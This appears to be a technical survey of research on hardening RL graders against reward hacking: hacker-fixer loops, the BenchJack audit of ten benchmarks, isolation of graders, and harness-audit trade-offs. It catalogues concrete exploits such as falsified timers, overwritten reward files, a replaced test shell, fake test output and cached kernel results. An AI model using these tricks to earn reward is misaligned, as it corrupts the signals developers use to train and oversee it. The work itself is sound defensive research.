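In June 2026, Zhong and colleagues published an automatic method for this, the hacker-fixer loop. It gives language models three roles: a hacker, a fixer and an honest solver. The loop first checks that the solver can pass the original task within four tries, and drops the task if it can't. Each round then has three steps:

1. **Attack.** The hacker tries to earn the reward without doing the task. It gets up to three tries per round, with a summary of its earlier failures. In the main version it can also read the grader's source code for the first eight rounds. If all three tries fail, the loop stops.
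2. **Patch.** The fixer studies the successful attack and edits a copy of the grader or the files that build the container. It can't change the task's instruction. If the "attack" was really a legitimate solution, the fixer can say so and leave the grader alone.
3. **Validation.** The solver attempts the patched task honestly. If it passes, the loop keeps the patch. If it fails, the loop discards the patch and shows the fixer what went wrong.

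The hacker then has to find a new exploit against the patched grader. Each task goes through at most ten such rounds.

Zhong and colleagues ran the loop on KernelBench with Gemini 3 Flash as both hacker and fixer. To save time, they replaced the honest solver with each task's reference solution, which later caused problems. They then tested the result with stronger models. Gemini 3.1 Pro made 133 attacks based on 15 exploits from public reports. An attack counted as successful if the grader reported a speed-up of at least 12 times.

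| Attacker | Type of attack | Success before | Success after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Known exploits | 62% | 0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Its own ideas | 76% | 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Known exploits | 44% | 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Its own ideas | 61% | 0% |

They tested only the grader for task 001, which is reasonable because all the tasks had started with the same grader. A bigger limitation is that they collected the attacks once and rescored the same programs against each new version of the grader. They argue that an attacker who can't see the grader and gets no feedback would write the same programs anyway. That is true of their test, but a policy in training gets feedback, because every reward gives it information about what the grader accepts.

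### A shared pool of patches

The loop worked on a separate copy of the grader for each task. Without shared patches, 100 fixers would each have had to write their own check for the falsified timer, so Zhong and colleagues gave them a shared pool of patches in a Git repository. A fixer could add a patch only if it was general enough for other tasks. When new patches appeared, the loop skipped the next attack on each of the other tasks and merged the patches instead. It couldn't skip two attacks in a row on the same task, so the search for exploits continued on every task.

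Over 14 rounds, including the merging rounds, 45 tasks contributed 171 patches. The final grader for task 001 contained patches from 13 other tasks and none from task 001 itself. They fell into six groups:

| Protection | What the patches do |
|---|---|
| Separate processes | Run the reference program and the submission apart |
| Saved originals | Store trusted copies of basic functions before the submission loads |
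| Hidden grader state | Keep the submission from inspecting the grader while it runs |
| Output checks | Reject outputs that postpone the real calculation |
| Safer timing | Wait for all work on the graphics processor to finish, and vary the warm-up |
| Unpredictable inputs | Choose test inputs that the submission can't guess |

Zhong and colleagues also ran the loop without the pool and without access to the source code. These are the success rates for Gemini 3.1 Pro afterwards:

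| Hacker reads the grader | Shared pool | Known exploits | Its own ideas |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | 52% | 20% |
| No | Yes | 6% | 0% |
| Yes | No | 2% | 0% |
| Yes | Yes | 0% | 0% |

Either addition provides most of the protection. Once the hacker can read the grader, the pool's main benefit on KernelBench is avoiding duplicate work.

A developer who controls the whole pipeline may not need a pool of patches. If every task calls one central grader instead of using its own copy, the developer can fix a flaw in the grader with one patch and undo a bad patch with one change. The pool is more useful when tasks already have their own copies of the grader and those copies have begun to differ.

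### How an over-strict patch came back

The KernelBench grader that blocked every attack also rejected nearly every honest solution. Before hardening, it accepted 98% of Gemini 3.1 Pro's honest attempts and 90% of Opus 4.7's, but by round 8 it accepted none from either model.

The cause was the shortcut in validation. The task instructions show models a standard PyTorch function for submitting custom programs, but the reference solution never uses it. One patch, meant to stop submissions from inspecting the grader, broke that function. The reference solution still passed, so the loop kept the patch, which then spread to other tasks through the pool.

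In round 11, the fixer for task 001 happened to test the merged patches on a small solution of its own that used the function. The solution failed, so the fixer narrowed the patch. The grader then accepted 94% of Gemini's honest solutions and 22% of Opus's, and still blocked every attack. But the other tasks lacked this correction. In rounds 12 and 13, the broad patch from the pool was merged into task 001 again, which overwrote the correction, and acceptance fell back to zero.

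Zhong and colleagues finally repaired the grader outside the loop. They showed a fixer one legitimate solution that had failed and asked for the smallest change that would let it pass. The fixer relaxed two checks. The grader then accepted 98% of Gemini's honest solutions and 92% of Opus's, and the attack success rate stayed at zero. The second check had run each timed calculation in a new thread, which broke programs written in a style that Opus often used and Gemini rarely did. In training, such a grader would penalize that style even when the program was correct.

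The headline drop in attack success, from 62% to 0%, is for the grader after this extra repair. The loop's raw output also had 0% attack success, but so would a grader that always returned zero, and training on it would have taught the policy nothing.

Relaxing a check can also let exploits back in. When Zhong and colleagues applied the same relaxation to the grader from round 5, the success rate of Gemini's own attacks rose from 0% to 61%. So each change to a shared grader needs two tests, one with known exploits and one with correct solutions written in several styles. The developer should repeat both tests after every merge and put corrections into the shared version so the next merge doesn't erase them.

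### Smaller gains on Terminal-Bench

Terminal-Bench tasks share much less of their grading than KernelBench tasks do. They have similar start-up scripts, but each has its own tests. The pool could therefore supply patches for the common scripts and not for the checks that decide whether a particular job is done. Zhong and colleagues hardened 77 of these tasks, this time with a model as the honest solver, and tested them with Gemini 3.1 Pro:

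| Attempts that earned reward | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Known exploits | 50% | 39% |
| The attacker's own ideas | 39% | 17% |
| Honest solutions | 76% | 65% |

The known exploits were the eight from the replay experiment described earlier. All of them succeeded less often, but the background process that overwrites the test script still worked in 73% of attempts, down from 87%.

The loss of 11 points in honest solutions is about as large as the gain against known exploits. In one task, the model has to debug a logistic regression, a simple statistical classifier. The fixer added a test that compares the program's gradients with a reference. The test blocked submissions that faked convergence, but it also rejected solutions that had added regularization, a common and legitimate technique. A single honest attempt per patch had been too few to catch tests that reject valid solutions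 in this way.

Merging patches may have contributed to the loss. In a comparison that combined the original results from several runs, honest success fell by 14.5 points with both the pool and access to the source code, but by 6.7 points with access alone. With the pool alone, it fell by 2.2 points, but the success rate of known exploits rose from 52% to 56%. Zhong and colleagues argue that a hacker that couldn't read the grader never tried exploits of this kind, so the fixers left them open while adding more shell code that the hacker could tamper with.

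Some tasks can't be repaired well by changing only the grader's code. One requires the model to overwrite a file several times before deleting it, so that nobody can recover the contents. From inside the container, the result looks the same as ordinary deletion. The developer would have to give the grader access to the underlying storage or drop the task.

### Why new exploits worked after BenchJack's patches

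The BenchJack audit, which found working exploits for ten benchmarks, continued with a test of repairs. Wang and colleagues gave a coding agent the exploits and the list of flaws and had it patch each benchmark. The original exploits almost entirely stopped working. They then ran BenchJack again on the patched versions:

| Benchmark | Tasks hacked before | After patching, with a new exploit | What the patches missed |
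|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierSWE | 100% | 100% | The model could still write the reward file |
| MLE-bench | 99% | 99% | Public data still revealed the hidden labels |
| Terminal-Bench | 100% | 95% | The model could replace the shell that ran the tests |
| SkillsBench | 90% | 90% | The clean-up removed false programs only below a certain size |
| SWE-bench Verified | 100% | 80% | The submitted code could still print false test results |
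| NetArena | 99% | 69% | The grader still ran the model's code in its own process |
| SWE-bench Pro | 100% | 23% | Test settings in some subfolders survived the clean-up |
| AgentBench | 33% | 15% | Some checks still ran in the model's container |
| OSWorld | 100% | 8% | A model could wait a few turns, then declare a task impossible |
| WebArena | 100% | 6% | One long answer matched many short expected answers |

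Anyone who had only replayed the original exploits would have concluded that all ten benchmarks were safe.

The repaired Terminal-Bench harness printed a secret random code before and after the test results and ignored everything outside the two codes, so a false result printed elsewhere no longer counted. But the model had administrator rights in the container where the tests ran, so it could replace the shell that ran them and make a false result appear between the codes.

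Wang and colleagues conclude that isolation was the best predictor of whether a patch held. A grader is isolated if the data it reads comes from a different user account, process or container than the model's. Without isolation, each patch was one more file or program that the model could change. For example, the patched SWE-bench Pro closed the network, saved test output to a separate location, and interpreted that output outside the container, while the patched SWE-bench Verified relied more on forbidding particular file names. The new exploit for Verified used a different file name.

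Protection varied across task families even in SWE-bench Pro. The new exploits worked on 23% of its 731 tasks overall, but that included about 64% of the 266 tasks from Python projects and none of the other 465.

MLE-bench shows that isolation alone can fail. Its patches kept the private answers out of the model's container, but a model could still download the original public data and match it to the test questions.

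Wang and colleagues then repeated the patching on the four benchmarks where the first round had worked best: AgentBench, WebArena, OSWorld and SWE-bench Pro. The share of hackable tasks fell in each of three rounds and ended below 10% on all four, reaching zero on OSWorld and WebArena. Because these benchmarks were chosen for their first-round results, the figures are weak evidence of how well repeated patching would work on benchmarks with weaker isolation.

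The patching loop also had no honest solver, so part of the improvement could have come from graders that reject correct solutions along with hacks. For example, one OSWorld patch gives an automatic zero on any task whose expected answer comes from the computer the model controls, so those tasks can no longer be hacked or solved.

### Isolating the grader first

In October 2026, Zeng and colleagues published a revised version of the hacker-fixer loop that starts with isolation. It runs the reference solution in a disposable container, records which files change, and uses that record to list the files a submission should contain. It then grades each submission in a fresh container that receives only the files on the list. The loop can shorten or extend the list as it finds new exploits.

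Validation is also stricter. A reviewer first rejects patches that remove real checks or change what the task requires. The loop then replays every stored legitimate solution. Last, a solver that hasn't seen the grader attempts the task from the beginning. On one task, all 11 stored solutions passed with the patch in place, but the new solver's program needed a file that the patch had left off the list. The loop rejected the patch, and the fixer added the file.

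Zeng and colleagues tested several versions on 102 Terminal-Bench tasks, with Claude Opus 5 as both attacker and honest solver:

| Version | Honest attempts passed | Its own attacks | Known exploits | Attacks with the grader's source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 93.1% | 69.9% | 95.4% | 99.3% |
| Isolation only | 94.4% | 30.1% | 18.3% | 96.1% |
| Isolation and 15 rounds | 91.2% | 12.1% | 5.2% | 63.1% |
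| 15 rounds without isolation | 91.2% | 33.3% | 82.0% | 92.8% |
| Isolation and 15 rounds without validation | 71.2% | 7.5% | 4.9% | 57.5% |

Isolation blocked most of the known exploits before anyone had patched them. Without it, 15 rounds of patching left 82% of those exploits working. Isolation is the first repair to make for a developer with a large pool of tasks and little time, because it doesn't require predicting the next exploit.

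Isolation is harder on KernelBench, where the grader has to run the submitted program to time it. Zeng and colleagues moved the timing into a separate process and then ran the loop. On one task, the hacker returned correct results during the accuracy check and zeros during timing. The fixer then checked the timed outputs too. The hacker then calculated one correct result and kept returning it, because every timed call used the same input. The next patch supplied a new input for every call, and the following three attacks failed.

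After hardening, attackers succeeded in at most 2% of attempts when they couldn't read the KernelBench grader's source code, and in 44% to 81%, depending on the model, when they could. The June result of 0% also came from attackers without the source code, so it doesn't show that the flaws were gone. Hiding the code helps, but a policy that trains against the grader for millions of rollouts may learn much of what it could have learned by reading the code.

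For KernelBench, Zeng and colleagues also replaced the pool of patches with shared notes. Each note describes an exploit, a repair, any harm to legitimate solutions, and whether the repair passed validation. A fixer can reuse the idea, but the new patch must pass validation on the fixer's own task. This would probably have stopped the over-strict patch from returning in the June experiment.

The hardening cost an average of $1.45 per task on Terminal-Bench and $4.42 on KernelBench, not counting some of the review calls. Both amounts are small for a task that sells for $200 or more.

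### One well-audited harness or several

All these repairs take effort, and a developer has to decide where to focus it. They can put every task on one harness and audit it thoroughly, or build several harnesses so that a flaw in one can't affect every task.

Suppose a developer has 100 days for audits. In this invented example, each harness starts with a serious flaw, and an audit of t days misses it with probability exp(−t/20). Each harness also has a 10% chance of a flaw in the auditors' blind spot, which no amount of time would reveal. If either flaw remains, the policy can hack every task on that harness. Then

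chance that a harness is corrupt = 1 − 0.9 × [1 − exp(−t/20)]

If the developer divides the days and the tasks equally, and the harnesses are independent, the results are:

| Harnesses | Audit days for each | Expected share of tasks corrupted | Chance that all are corrupted | Chance that none are |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 11% | 11% | 89% |
| 2 | 50 | 17% | 3.0% | 68% |
| 5 | 20 | 43% | 1.5% | 6% |

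Using five harnesses makes a total loss much less likely, but it quadruples the expected damage and makes it almost certain that some tasks are corrupt. Using two gives most of the protection against total loss, with a much smaller increase in the expected damage and in the chance that some tasks are corrupt.

**Whether the blind spots are independent.** If the same auditors would overlook the same kind of flaw everywhere, all five harnesses have the blind-spot flaw together or not at all. The chance that all are corrupt is then

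0.1 + 0.9 × [exp(−20/20)]⁵ ≈ 10.6%

This is exactly the figure for one harness with 100 days, because five 20-day audits are as likely to miss all five ordinary flaws as one 100-day audit is to miss one. The expected share of corrupted tasks is still 43%. In this example, then, five harnesses are better than one only because they have different blind spots. A developer shouldn't assume that harnesses will differ in this way, since separate authors and models often make the same mistakes.

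Whether to use one harness or several depends on how much audit time there is. With 500 days, each of five harnesses could get 100. The expected share of corrupted tasks would be 10.6%, compared with 10.0% if one harness got all 500 days. If the harnesses' blind spots were independent, the chance that every task is corrupted would fall to about 1 in 75,000. Several harnesses make sense once further auditing of the first one no longer turns up flaws.

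Whether one harness is better than several depends on how much damage a partial flaw does. If a policy learns to hack whenever at least a fifth of its tasks reward hacking, the run is ruined 94% of the time with five harnesses and 11% of the time with one. If the damage is proportional to the number of corrupt tasks, one harness is still better on average. Several harnesses are better mainly for a developer who can tolerate many corrupt tasks but not a pool in which every task is corrupt.

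A developer who uses several harnesses can spot a flaw by comparing reward between them. If the developer can then quickly remove the affected tasks, a partial flaw does much less damage.

The results from Zeng and colleagues offer a rough check on the shape of the audit curve. After isolation, Opus 5 could hack 47% of the Terminal-Bench tasks at least once in three tries without seeing the grader. This fell to 28% after two rounds of the loop, 20% after five and 18% after 15. An exponential curve plus a blind spot would produce this kind of quick fall and plateau. Successful attacks with the source code declined more steadily, so the plateau may partly reflect the limits of what Opus 5 could find without seeing the grader. Rounds of the loop aren't equivalent to days of auditing, and nobody has published comparable figures for whole harnesses.

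When audit time is limited, one isolated, well-audited harness is usually the better choice for giving reward. A second harness from a different team may then be more useful as a strict grader on a sample of rollouts, where its flaws can't earn the policy any reward.

### Varying the scaffold doesn't vary the grader

Training a policy with several agent scaffolds does not necessarily give a pool this kind of variety. In *Multi-Harness Reinforcement Learning for Coding Agents*, where "harness" means the scaffold, Le, Cheng and colleagues (September 2026) collected attempts by an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model through four scaffolds: Aider, OpenHands, Qwen Code and SWE-agent. They trained the model on these attempts, then tested it on SWE-bench Verified with the same four scaffolds and a fifth that it had not trained with. They graded every submission with the same hidden tests, whichever scaffold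 produced it.

Changing the scaffold can change how easily the model finds an exploit. For example, a scaffold that only allowed file edits would prevent a model from leaving a background process running. But if the model submits a patch that falsifies the test report, the grader accepts it whichever scaffold the model used. When the flaw is in the grader, environments that share a test script therefore belong to one family, even if they use five different scaffolds.

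The study is about skill and doesn't measure reward hacking. Le and colleagues tested two ways of calculating the advantage, one that compared rollouts only within a scaffold and one that pooled all four. Across the training scaffolds, the model improved by an average of 0.48 points with the first method and 0.77 with the second. The gap between the best and worst scaffolds was 7.13 points. Neither method produced a statistically significant gain on the fifth scaffold. Le and colleagues also didn't compare these results with training on a single scaffold, so it's unclear how much the variety of scaffolds contributed.

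Pooling could make an exploit spread faster, although the study didn't test this. Suppose an exploit works in only one scaffold, every rollout there uses it, and honest attempts in the other scaffolds fail. The hacking rollouts would have an advantage of zero if compared only with one another, but pooling also compares them with the failures, so their advantage becomes positive and training reinforces the exploit.

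Le and colleagues also found that their rollouts shared container storage, so edits from one experimental condition appeared in the evaluation of another. Adding more scaffolds would not have fixed this. They fixed it by giving each job its own storage.
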